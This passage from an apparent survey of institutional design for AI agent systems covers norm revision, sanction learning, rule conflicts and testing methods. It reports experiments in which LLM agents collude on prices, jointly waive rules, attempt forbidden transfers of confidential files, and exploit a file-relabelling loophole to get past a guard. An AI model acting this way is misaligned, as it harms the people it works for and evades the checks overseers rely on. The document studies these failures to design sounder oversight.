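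In other tests, prompts helped only partly. According to *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), a prompt that stressed competition cut GPT-5's most collusive episodes but left its usual prices mostly above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in markets run by DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices somewhat. A regulator that deducted expected damages from firms' profits brought prices close to the competitive equilibrium, at least under the prompt that had led to the most collusion. Adding a new competitor had the strongest effect.

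Garra's result supports the general claim that changing incentives works better than words alone, but also shows that punishment isn't the only way to change them. Some models respond to an instruction, and a new competitor can reduce collusion without any punishment, so *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) goes too far in describing the Cournot experiment as proof that curbing collusion requires strict enforcement. The paper also notes that such studies often have only two agents and fixed rules of interaction. A prohibition is very easy to add, so an operator could reasonably test one on the actual models first and keep penalties for the cases where it fails.

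The timing of a penalty may matter as well as its size. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), language-model agents that checked each other's work jointly waived a rule. They kept colluding after the researchers removed the incentive, because they remembered earlier rounds, and often part of that memory was enough to sustain the collusion. The firms in the Cournot experiment also keep notes, so a fine may have less effect after they have settled into a division of the market than it would have earlier, and the operator might have to clear the notes too. However, the agents in *Sticky Collusion* were waiving a rule that nobody could satisfy, and the operator should repair such a rule before punishing anyone for breaking it.

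## Changing norms and reconciling several institutions at run time

Rules that suit a system when they are written can become unsuitable later. In the wireless grid, a handset that has received a chunk must send one before it may receive another. This rule saves energy only while the cellular link uses far more battery per bit than the local one. If the operator upgrades its network and narrows that gap, the rule will keep restricting handsets even though it no longer saves energy. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) gives other reasons to change rules while a system runs, such as the failure of many sensors in a network or a voting procedure that members have learned to manipulate.

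An institution has to specify who may propose a rule change, who decides on it, when it takes effect and what happens to obligations and violations already on record. Artikis describes work by Serban and Minsky on systems where several components enforce the rules and cannot all switch at the same instant, so different versions of a rule apply for a while. One governor could then record a receipt as a violation while another records the same receipt as lawful. The grid can largely avoid this problem because every contract has its own instance of the institution. New contracts can start under the new rules while existing ones finish under the old, which works well as long as contracts are short.

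### Withdrawing the sharing rule

Suppose Alice and Bob share a file of six chunks. Alice starts with x1, x3 and x5, and Bob with the rest. Alice sends x1 and then x3, so Bob receives twice in a row and the governor records a violation. They then agree to withdraw the sharing rule, and Alice sends x5. *Abrogation* ends the rule only for the future, while *annulment* also cancels its past effects, including the recorded violation.

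| Entry in the record | Rule kept | Abrogation | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's chunks at the end | All six | All six | All six |
| Bob's receipt of x3 | Violation | Violation | Lawful |
| Bob's permission just before x5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's receipt of x5 | Violation | Lawful | Lawful |

Simply deleting the rule from the InstAL specification would not produce the abrogation column. By the time of the withdrawal, Bob has already lost his permission to receive, and the deletion also removes the rule that would restore it, so x5 becomes a second violation of a norm that no longer exists. The withdrawal therefore has to be an event with an effect of its own:

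`withdrawSharing initiates perm(intReceive(H,X));`

Artikis avoids the problem by recomputing permissions in every state from the rules in force. A designer could do the same in InstAL with non-inertial fluents, but would then need an extra fluent to record whether each handset has sent anything since its last receipt.

Obligations also outlast the rules that create them. If the auction house abolishes its five o'clock payment deadline at four, a buyer who won a crate that morning still has an obligation to pay by five. The house has to decide whether to end that obligation, replace it or leave it in force.

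Annulment takes more work because the governor has to go back to an earlier state, as it does for a late report, and recompute from there without the rule. This requires a full history of events. The new record changes nothing outside the institution, so Bob does not get back an exchange that another handset has already refused him. Artikis reports that Governatori and colleagues formalised ways to remove a norm with all its effects and ways to remove it while keeping some or all of the effects it has already had. A designer could, for example, cancel a violation but keep a fine that somebody has already paid.

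Abrogation suits a rule that was reasonable until circumstances changed, while annulment suits one that was faulty from the start. Bob broke the rule while it was in force, and other handsets used battery power to comply with it, which favors abrogation. But Bob has a fairly good case for annulment, because Alice's sending put him in violation. If annulments became routine, however, agents would come to expect them and penalties would deter less.

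### Changing a protocol through another protocol

In Artikis's dynamic protocols, agents change the rules while the system runs. His example is a group of agents that share a processor. A chair grants one agent at a time exclusive use of it, called the floor. The designers leave three features of the protocol open: how the chair picks the next agent (four options), how many times in a row an agent may get the floor (3, 6 or 9), and whether the holder may run anything or only what it asked to run. This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 sets of rules. Agents can only move among these 24, so designers can check each one in advance. They rule out three sets that would give priority to agents that request a particular use and then let them do something else.

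A change goes through these steps:

1. An agent proposes another set of rules. It has the power to do so only if it is an ordinary member, the proposed set is not one of those ruled out, and no other vote on the same protocol is in progress.
2. Another member seconds the proposal. Otherwise it lapses.
3. If nobody objects, the new rules take effect.
4. If somebody objects, the two sides argue and then the members vote. Members under sanction have no vote.
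5. If the motion passes and the chair declares it carried, the new rules take effect.

Members can change the majority required for such a vote only through a vote at the next level up. The rules of the top level are fixed.

Artikis also limits which proposals are permitted. One limit favours gradual change. Designers give each option a number and measure how far apart two sets of rules are, for instance by adding up weighted differences:

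distance = w₁|a₁ − b₁| + w₂|a₂ − b₂| + w₃|a₃ − b₃|

Here a and b are the two sets of rules, and each w is the weight of one feature. Suppose the limits of 3, 6 and 9 turns are numbered 0, 1 and 2, every weight is 1, and the largest permitted distance is 1. Members who want to go from 3 turns to 9 must then adopt 6 first, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake.

The other limit concerns expected utility, which might depend on the average wait for the floor. A proposal is permitted only if its expected utility reaches a minimum or exceeds that of the current rules. When the current rules fall below the minimum, members are obliged to propose a permitted alternative. Artikis warns that badly chosen limits could leave most sets of rules with no permitted replacement, and recommends checking for this in advance.

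### Rules about making rules

A proposal in Artikis's protocol can take effect even if it is forbidden, as can a seller's bid on her own crate. King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, finds that governments and organisations also face separate constraints on what they should do and what they can do. A government *should* respect treaties and human rights charters when it designs a law, but it *can* enact the law only through its own legislative procedure.

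To address what rules should require, King arranges institutions in levels. The lowest level has concrete rules for agents, and higher levels have abstract norms about what those rules may require. Counts-as rules connect the levels. For example, an obligation on phone companies to store call records might count as an interference with privacy, which a charter prohibits. The program can then detect that the obligation itself violates the charter, whatever the phone companies do. King applies this to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its Data Retention Directive and a set of data retention regulations. The grid could have a higher-level norm against rules that put one agent in violation through another agent's act, and the sharing rule would violate that norm.

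When a lower institution does not comply, King's system searches for the smallest additions, deletions and modifications of counts-as rules that would make it comply. This preserves as much of the designers' intent as possible, although the smallest change to the text may not be the one that affects agents least.

For the "can", King uses counts-as rules that modify other rules. A vote in parliament, for instance, counts as enacting a change. He points out that it is hard to determine whether a change is legal, because a change can alter the context on which rule changes depend. Suppose handsets vote on whether to annul the sharing rule, members with violations have no vote, and the motion needs the vote of Bob, who has violated the rule. If his vote counts, the annulment cancels his violation, so he was entitled to vote. If it does not count, the violation stands, so he was not entitled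 to vote. Both accounts are consistent. A retroactive change could also defeat itself by disqualifying the members who voted for it. The simplest remedy is to judge each vote by the record at the time of the vote, and to let no later change reopen that question.

### Learning sanctions from traffic

Neither Artikis nor King explains how to choose which new rule to adopt. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) sketches a control loop in which a component monitors a running system, compares its behaviour with the norms and objectives, and decides which norms to revise. In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz build and test a loop of this kind that revises sanctions.

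The test world is a simulated two-lane ring road. The city wants cars to complete the loop quickly and few cars to stop. It sets a maximum speed and a minimum distance between cars, and the fine for breaking each norm can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Drivers differ in how fast and how close they like to drive and in how much they will pay to do so. When the four types of driver are equally common, at most half the drivers are willing to break a norm at a fine of 1, a quarter at 2 and none at 3.

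The program records how often drivers break each norm and whether the road meets its objectives. From these records it builds a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one fact depends on others. It then estimates how much the number of violations would have to change. For a single norm the condition is

P(O) + [P(O | violated) − P(O | obeyed)] × Δ ≥ t

where O means that the road meets its objectives, Δ is the change in the probability of a violation, and t is the target. Suppose half the drivers are speeding and the road meets its objectives half the time. The estimate is 20% when drivers speed and 80% when they comply, and the target is 80%. Then 0.5 − 0.6Δ ≥ 0.8, so Δ must be −0.5. Speeding has to stop altogether, and the fine has to rise from 1 to 3. When violations help, the bracket is positive and the program suggests more of them, if necessary by cutting the fine to 0,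 which disables the norm.

What accompanies success in the data may not cause it. Every driver in a traffic jam obeys the speed limit, so obedience could look harmful. The program partly corrects for this by keeping separate estimates for different conditions, such as heavy traffic or an obstacle in the road. It also tries each new fine on the road, so it eventually discards any that do not work.

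Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 12 experiments that combined three populations of drivers with four pairs of norms. Each experiment had 256 possible configurations, from 16 combinations of fines in each of two traffic conditions. They started each of six search strategies from every configuration and counted the revisions it needed to find an acceptable one. The strategy that estimates the changes for both norms jointly did best when acceptable configurations were rarest. The last column gives the expected number of revisions for a random search that never repeats a configuration, calculated from the number of acceptable ones.

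| Acceptable configurations | Joint estimate, average revisions | Other five strategies | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 256 | 12.2 | 20.6 to 52.3 | 63.3 |
| 4 of 256 | 8.0 | 10.4 to 36.6 | 50.4 |
| 6 of 256 | 12.4 | 5.5 to 16.5 | 35.7 |
| 84 of 256 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 2.0 |

Learning clearly helps when good configurations are rare, but the joint estimate adds nothing when they are common. The paper calls the acceptable configurations "optimal", but its target varied from 0.99 in some experiments to 0.5 in one, so an "optimal" road could still miss its objectives half the time. Real drivers would also spend time under ineffective fines with every revision. In the hardest experiment, even the best strategy needed 162 revisions from its worst starting point.

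The method also depends on norms that never conflict and on an accurate estimate of what drivers will pay. A speed camera cannot measure a driver's budget, though a city could estimate it from how the number of violations changes when fines change.

Sometimes a norm's content has to change as well as its sanction. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) explains why data help. A city cannot usefully prohibit collisions, because drivers do not control them directly, but the data may show that collisions always happen at very high speeds, which drivers do control. The paper proves that finding a minimal revision of this kind is NP-complete, so exact methods may take too long on large records. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2023), Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues report that norms revised from data in a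 traffic simulator were significantly more accurate than the originals.

### Revisions that agents ask for

On the ring road, the city's objectives determine every revision, without input from the drivers. *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) lets agents start a revision. An agent that encounters a problem reports what it did, what happened and what it expected. The report goes to a *synthesiser*, an agent that is responsible for a group of others and sees only their part of the record. The synthesiser takes a trace of up to seven states around the event and gives it to a program that learns logical rules, much as Corapi and colleagues did with hand-written test cases. If the program finds a revision, the other synthesisers vote on it, and a final authority called the Oracle accepts or rejects it.

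In the experiments, eight agents explored two rooms. The researchers planted a fault in the institution each time and ran each experiment eight times.

| Planted fault | Right repair | Runs with the right repair |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for the first agent to enter a room | Delete the rule | 6 |
| No rule to record that an agent is in a room | Add the rule | 5 |
| A capacity limit without an exception for meetings | Add the exception | 8 |
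| The penalty for the first agent, plus an impossible condition in another rule | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 |

The failures came from gaps in the information available to a synthesiser. If the trace lacked the state after an agent's action, the program could not learn the action's effect. In the second experiment, the researchers had to stop three runs by hand because the learning program did not finish. They also marked in advance which rules the program could change, since the search would otherwise have been too large. The results show that the method can repair a known fault in a small institution, but not whether it could find an unknown fault in a large one.

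These agents obeyed every norm and blamed the institution for every problem. In an open system, an agent could also ask for the removal of a norm that inconveniences it. *Evolving Normative Systems* (De Vos, 2025) still presents agent-directed synthesis as current work. With language-model agents, a model could draft the new rule from a complaint in ordinary language, and a solver could replay the trace to check that the draft fixes the problem. The replay would not show whether the draft also permits something harmful that no agent has tried yet.

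### One agent under two institutions

An agent may have to follow the rules of several institutions at once, and each can change its rules separately. *InstAL* (Padget, Elakehal et al., 2016) links institutions through a *bridge institution*, whose two kinds of rule let an event in one institution generate an event in another, or start or end a fluent there. In the paper's example, publication, review, decision and notification in a tendering process are separate institutions connected by a bridge.

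Suppose the stadium has an institution of its own for radio use. When a steward raises the alarm, it ends everybody's permission to transmit, so that the emergency services have clear channels. Suppose also that the grid has replaced its sharing rule with an obligation to send a chunk before the contract closes. During an alarm, Bob's position is:

- In the grid: `obl(share(bob), closeContract, misuse)`
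- In the stadium: no `perm(transmit(bob))`

A program that only compared the names of events would miss this conflict, because the event is called sharing in one institution and transmitting in the other. To detect it, a program has to use the counts-as rules to find the exogenous events that would meet the obligation, then check whether each would also generate something that another institution prohibits. Here, the only event that would meet the obligation is sending a chunk, which counts as both sharing and transmitting.

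The program also has to look ahead, because Bob can satisfy both institutions by waiting if the alarm ends before the contract closes. An answer set solver can search for a sequence of events that violates neither norm, and the norms genuinely conflict only if it finds none. Nobody knows when a real alarm will end, so the governor can at best warn Bob that a conflict is possible.

There are several ways to resolve a conflict, and each has a cost.

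| Resolution | How it works here | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the institutions | The stadium's norms always prevail | The grid's norms yield even when the stadium's reason is trivial |
| Revise the rules in advance | The grid adds an exception for alarms | Independence, since the owners have to coordinate every change |
| Link them with a bridge rule | The alarm suspends the obligation, and its end restores it | The grid has to trust the stadium's reports |
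| Let the agent choose | Bob breaks one norm and accepts the sanction | Predictability, since Bob may pick the cheaper sanction |

In *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013) favour leaving the choice to agents when the designer cannot specify the right answer for every situation. Their example of a justified violation is a driver in Britain who crosses to the right-hand side of the road to get past a landslip. They add that agents in an open system accept its norms voluntarily, because they can leave. This argument is much less persuasive once an agent has commitments. For example, Alice loses her chunks if Bob leaves the grid halfway through a contract.

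For the stadium, the bridge rule seems best. Transmitting during an alarm is dangerous, so the choice should not depend on whether Bob minds the stadium's fine more than a bad record in the grid. Revising the rules in advance would work too, but Morris-Martin and colleagues note that Li and colleagues' existing method for resolving conflicts between InstAL institutions runs only at design time and needs manual work. It would have to be repeated whenever either institution changed.

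Coordination of this sort seems to be largely missing among language-model agents. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a collection of agents that separate users deploy on the internet and that find one another through open registries, using a checklist of 64 functions drawn from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Public evidence showed at most 19% of the functions in place (17% to 30% under different assumptions) and no coordination between institutions. The percentages depend on one author's yes-or-no judgements and on whether Parsons's list suits software. The lack of coordination is the more useful finding, because an agent moving between services can meet conflicting rules whatever checklist is used.

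### Rule changes that serve their proposers

The main objection to letting agents change the rules is that some will do so for their own benefit. In Artikis's demonstration, for example, four of six members have requested the floor, in the order 1, 2, 3, 5, and the chair serves them in that order. Members 3 and 5 want a random choice instead, which would raise each one's chance of going next from zero to one in four. A contested change needs a 75% majority, which they do not have.

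Member 3 therefore proposes that future votes need only a simple majority, which passes by five votes to one. Member 5 then proposes the random choice, which passes by three votes to two, and soon afterwards the chair gives the floor to member 3. Under the old majority requirement, the second motion would have failed even with member 5's own vote. Member 2, who was second in the queue, voted for the simple majority but against the random choice.

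The random choice had a lower expected utility than the existing rule and fell below the minimum, so the safeguards forbade member 5's proposal, and member 5 lost its vote as a sanction. But the proposal still took effect, because member 5 had the power to make it. The deterrence condition from the Cournot experiment also applies here, and the sanction does not meet it because losing one vote matters less than gaining a better place in the queue. Artikis could have made permission a requirement for power, so that a forbidden proposal had no effect. The system would then depend heavily on its utility estimates, and a wrong estimate could block a change that everybody needed.

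Other safeguards have weaknesses too. A limit on distance slows a majority but does not stop it, since several permitted steps can add up to a large change. Taking votes away from offenders gives a majority a reason to adopt rules that its opponents are likely to break. Artikis suggests that designers might exclude recent arrivals from voting. This would help against somebody who registers a hundred handsets just before a vote, but it would also leave genuine newcomers under rules they had no part in making.

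Morris-Martin and colleagues rely on the Oracle to reject dangerous revisions. In their experiment with room capacity, some revision tasks proposed deleting the limit. The synthesisers are poorly placed to stop this, because each approves a revision if its own agents could then complete the action, and deleting a limit on entry makes entry easier for everybody. The Oracle rejected these proposals by consulting a list of revisions it will not accept. Whoever writes that list has the final say, and the list covers only the dangers that person thought of.

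Taking the decision away from agents, as on the ring road, also leaves the problem in place. Drivers who knew how the program learned could obey the speed limit while deliberately holding up traffic, so that compliance appeared to cause jams and the program lowered the fine. The city could also choose objectives that suited some drivers better than others.

A rule about timing would have prevented the gain in Artikis's example with little downside. If a new way of choosing the next agent had applied only to requests made after the vote, members 1 and 2 would have kept their places in the queue. Members 3 and 5 could still have argued for a random choice, but only for future requests, without knowing who would be first in line.

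## Testing whether the institution or the agent produces the behaviour

Suppose an auction has run for a year and no seller has bid on her own goods. The server may have blocked every attempt, or the sellers may all have been honest. The record looks the same either way, but if dishonest sellers join next year, only the block will still protect the buyers. Before relying on an institution, an operator needs to know whether the good behaviour would continue if the agents changed.

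*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an experiment showing that an absence of violations can come from agents' compliance or from the institution blocking them. A language-model agent in a simulated firm held a confidential file and could pass it to a colleague or, for a better result, to an outside specialist. The rules forbade sending it outside without approval or authorised sanitisation. With no institution, agents broke the rule in 46 of 384 runs. A detailed written rule in the prompt and a guard that checked every action each reduced violations to zero. Under the written rule, no agent attempted a violation, so the rule's success depended on agents choosing to follow it. Under the guard, agents attempted violations in 51 runs, and the guard blocked every attempt.

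### Changing one side at a time

A test can separate the two explanations by changing one side while the other stays fixed. Let Y(I, m) be the result with institution I and agents m. Then:

- effect of the institution = Y(I₁, m) − Y(I₀, m)
- effect of the agents = Y(I, m₁) − Y(I, m₀)

The effects of the institution and the agent can both depend on what the tester holds fixed. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers the same values, costs and payoffs under five sets of market rules. In a call market, traders submit sealed offers and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In a continuous double auction, traders arrive one at a time and accept an existing offer, post a new one or pass. The table gives the gains from trade that three of the four models achieved, as a percentage of the maximum.

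| Model | Call market | Continuous double auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 89.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 35.2 |

A tester who used only Gemini would strongly prefer the call market, and one who used only Claude Sonnet would prefer the auction. Testing every institution with every model is therefore safest, if the operator can afford it.

An institution can also get credit for something incidental, such as the extra model calls it makes. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, controls for this by keeping the procedure but breaking the signal it relies on:

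credit = gain with a working signal − gain with a broken signal

If checking only the format of reports improves accuracy as much as checking them against the evidence, the gain can't be attributed to the institution. In one of Han's experiments, a single report in a fixed set was false, and checking reports against the evidence raised accuracy by 50 percentage points compared with checking only their format. The improvement therefore came from what the check examined, not from having a check.

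Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, varied both the institution and the agent in the same game. Three agents with unequal resources must together contribute a set amount, and if they fall short, a rule decides who is eliminated. Chen compared five rules and seven models over 33,924 games. Changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. However, eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% of agents eliminated, and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58%.

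The length of the test also mattered. When the rule's text included a sentence identifying the poorest agent as the one to be eliminated, GPT-5.1 agents let the elimination happen in 81% of single-round games. Deleting that sentence cut the figure to 22%, although the rule still eliminated the poorest agent. With the sentence still deleted, the figure rose to 65% in three-round games, because agents inferred the rule from the first elimination. Chen recommends accepting a rule only for a particular model and setting, and testing again whenever the model, the prompt, the agents' resources or the rule changes.

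### The mine tribunal

The most thorough test of this kind so far is *Where Reliability Lives*, which applies both halves to a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow. An append-only ledger (the program can add entries but never change them) checks each attempted act against the state of the world. It accepts the act or refuses it with a machine-readable reason. The inhabitants' beliefs do not affect this check.

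In the first half of the study, the inhabitants are fixed programs without a language model, and only the institution changes. Saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night, and the faces collapse days later. A program called the tribunal then assigns blame, and the researchers compare its verdict with the true cause in the ledger. Tool marks would reveal sabotage, but the tribunal looks closely for them only if the collapse was a surprise. If the inhabitants already believed the face was failing, the tribunal relies on weaker evidence, such as beliefs about maintenance, and may blame an innocent inhabitant.

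The researchers changed one rule about the provenance of evidence so that each warning about a face keeps a record of the reading it replaced. The tribunal can then tell a face that had looked unsafe for weeks from one whose reading jumped overnight, and it examines the second kind closely. Both versions ran from the same eleven random starting points and produced 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces.

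| Verdict | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 75 |
| Unexplained | 28 | 28 |
| False accusation | 44 | 4 |

The number of unexplained cases did not change, so the tribunal did not avoid false accusations by giving up on more cases. Instead, the rule turned 40 wrong verdicts into right ones. Since the inhabitants were the same in both versions, the institution must have produced the improvement. The improvement was uneven across the ten starting points that the researchers compared in pairs. Five lost all their false accusations, one kept its four, and four had none to begin with.

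The provenance records were then gradually corrupted. Once half the records were missing, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102. The exact threshold was an artefact of how the simulation drew its random numbers. The more useful finding is that the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before, and one health indicator improved. An operator monitoring only the tribunal's verdicts would have missed the fault, because it was visible only in the number of sudden alarms inside the tribunal, which fell from 35 to zero.

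More evidence did not always help. With every tool mark hidden, a tribunal that could consult the inhabitants' beliefs made false accusations in 60 of 102 cases and left the other 42 unexplained, while a tribunal without access to those beliefs accused nobody. No inhabitant had seen the saboteurs, so the beliefs offered little except reasons to suspect the innocent. When the researchers added an accurate eyewitness, the tribunal with access correctly named 16 more saboteurs in 107 cases, and every accusation it based on eyewitness testimony was correct.

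### The same settlement with different agents

In the second half, the institution's enforcement stays fixed and the agents change. Five inhabitants have duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. Before the experiments, the researchers named five properties that should hold whatever the agents do:

- There is a single accepted history.
- The institution refuses every invalid act and gives a reason.
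- An agent can recover its duties from the institution's record alone.
- The institution never accepts the same work twice.
- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then impaired the agents, interrupted them, replaced them and misled them.

| Change to the agents | Effect on their work |
|---|---|
| Remove the filter that decides which observations become lasting beliefs | Accepted acts per run fell from 16.7 to 5.7 on average |
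| Stop every agent in the middle of a task and restart it with a fresh session | Work resumed 20 game-minutes after the stop |
| Replace all five with a language model | Accepted acts per quiet run rose from 16–18 to 321–429 |
| Give them a false report from a source they trust or cannot screen | Each run contained 837 to 992 useless attempts |

All five properties held in every run. The replacement agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and had no memory of their own, so after a restart they had only the information the institution provided. They still recovered their duties, and the institution accepted no work twice.

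The replacement agents also made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, none of them false. This is evidence more about the language model than about the institution, which never had a false claim to reject. The researchers acknowledge that the property held but was not stress-tested. The impaired agents made no invalid attempts either, so that experiment did not test how the institution refuses such attempts.

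The false report tested the institution's refusals much more heavily. It described a batch of ore that had never existed, and agents that accepted the report kept trying to work with the batch. The institution refused all 5,455 attempts. Agents set to distrust the source rejected the report and made no such attempts. The institution kept its record accurate in both cases, but it could not stop the agents that accepted the report from wasting a week.

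Part of the waste came from the original agents' design, since their decision process did not use refusals. In three runs, they ran into another agent's reservation on a resource they needed 42, 41 and 39 times, while the language-model agents did so once, once and three times. The researchers had identified this beforehand as the comparison most likely to go against their design, and they reported that their design lost.

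### How far the settlement result reaches

An obvious objection is that these five properties are unsurprising, because the designers built the institution to have them. The designers reply that engineers also build databases to stay consistent, and the interesting question is whether a database does so under load. That is a good answer for the refusals, which were tested by thousands of invalid attempts, but not for false completion claims, which a tester could easily have injected with a script.

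The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one invented world, with three runs per condition in the second half and a single replacement model. The team never changed the institution and the agents together, so the settlement cannot show the kind of interaction that appeared in Chupilkin's markets. The same team designed the system, ran the experiments and scored them, and it has not released the software that others would need to repeat them. However, it registered most of its predictions in advance and reported that the central one failed twice.

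The most serious gap is that no capable agent had a reason to look for a way round the institution. The confidential-file experiment gives some idea of what might happen if one did. X also tested a weaker guard, which checked only the file's current label. The agents knew this, but nobody told them to look for a loophole. In the runs where relabelling the file could make a forbidden transfer look permitted, DeepSeek V3.2 got the file out in 18 of 24 and Mistral Small 4 in four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini never did. A guard that checked the file's origin let no forbidden transfers through.

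A tester who used only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini would have approved the weaker guard. The experiment shows that an institution can pass with one set of agents and fail with another, even when its rules run as ordinary code. It cannot show how common such flaws are, because X planted this one deliberately.

### Seven historical institutions

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) made a broader comparison in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*. They turned seven historical political institutions into ways of organising language-model agents and ran them all on the same software. In their version of Tang China, for example, a planner drafts a proposal, a reviewer approves it or sends it back, and six ministries carry it out. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on 23 office tasks such as managing a calendar or drafting an email.

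| Institution | Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin–Han China | Chain of stages | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet party-state | Chain of stages | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Chain of stages | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | One review, with revision | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States | Five reviews | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
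| Edo Japan | Four units in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven voters | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

Each model did best under a different institution. The Tang design was the best for MiniMax and the worst for Gemini. Its review step helped MiniMax finish its work, but with Kimi the reviewer kept sending proposals back, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without approval.

On a second set of 104 longer tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank from about 60 points to between 8 and 12. Simple chains did best with all three models. The Qin–Han chain came first with both MiniMax and Gemini, which contradicts the paper's statement that the best institution differs for every combination of model and task set, though the best choice does depend on both.

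The scores come from one evaluation run per combination, without error bars, so small differences mean little. The paper reports a gap of more than 57 points between the best and worst institution within a single model. For MiniMax, that figure compares the Tang design with a single agent, and the gap between actual institutions is 45 points. The single MiniMax agent used about 9,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, compared with 92,000 for the Tang design, so some of its disadvantage may come from doing less work. This can't explain Gemini's result, where the Edo design used fewer tokens than the single agent but scored 24 points higher.

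These tasks reveal very little about norms because they are scored on whether the agents finished the work, so an agent that broke a rule on the way could still get full marks. The "institutions" are mostly ways of dividing and reviewing work, without a record of powers, permissions and obligations. The comparison is useful evidence that an arrangement tuned for one model may fail with another. To learn whether agents comply with norms, a tester would have to add tasks, as X did, in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to finish.

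### An acceptance checklist

An operator can combine these lessons into five tests and run them before accepting a system and after changing a model, prompt or rule.

| Test | What to do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed traces | Feed the governor recorded events with known outcomes, including at least one violation | The final state differs from the expected one, or two replays of the same trace disagree |
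| Injected violations | Have a script attempt every forbidden act, including false completion claims and relabelled files | A blocked act takes effect, or a sanctionable one leaves no violation on record |
| Lost events | Delete, delay and reorder some reports | A compliant agent ends up with a violation that nobody can correct, or the monitoring shows nothing unusual |
| Replaced agents | Repeat the tests with other models, with agents that have lost their memory, and with a capable agent rewarded for getting round the rules | A guarantee that held before now fails, such as the institution accepting the same work twice |
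| Lawful actions wrongly blocked | Set tasks whose lawful solution looks like a violation, such as sending out a properly sanitised file | The governor refuses the lawful act, or the agent never finishes after a justified block |

If the replacement agents get less work done, that may be a good reason to reject them, but it doesn't mean the institution has failed. The last test is meant to detect an institution that gets a perfect safety record by stopping everything. In X's experiment, the stronger guard blocked an attempt in 51 runs, and the task was still completed lawfully in 44 of them.

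No violations occurred in 384 runs, but the true violation rate could still be about 1%, as X points out. By the same formula, an operator would need about 3,800 runs without a violation to rule out a rate above 0.1%. These limits apply only to agents and situations like those in the test, so an agent that actively searches for loopholes needs separate tests.
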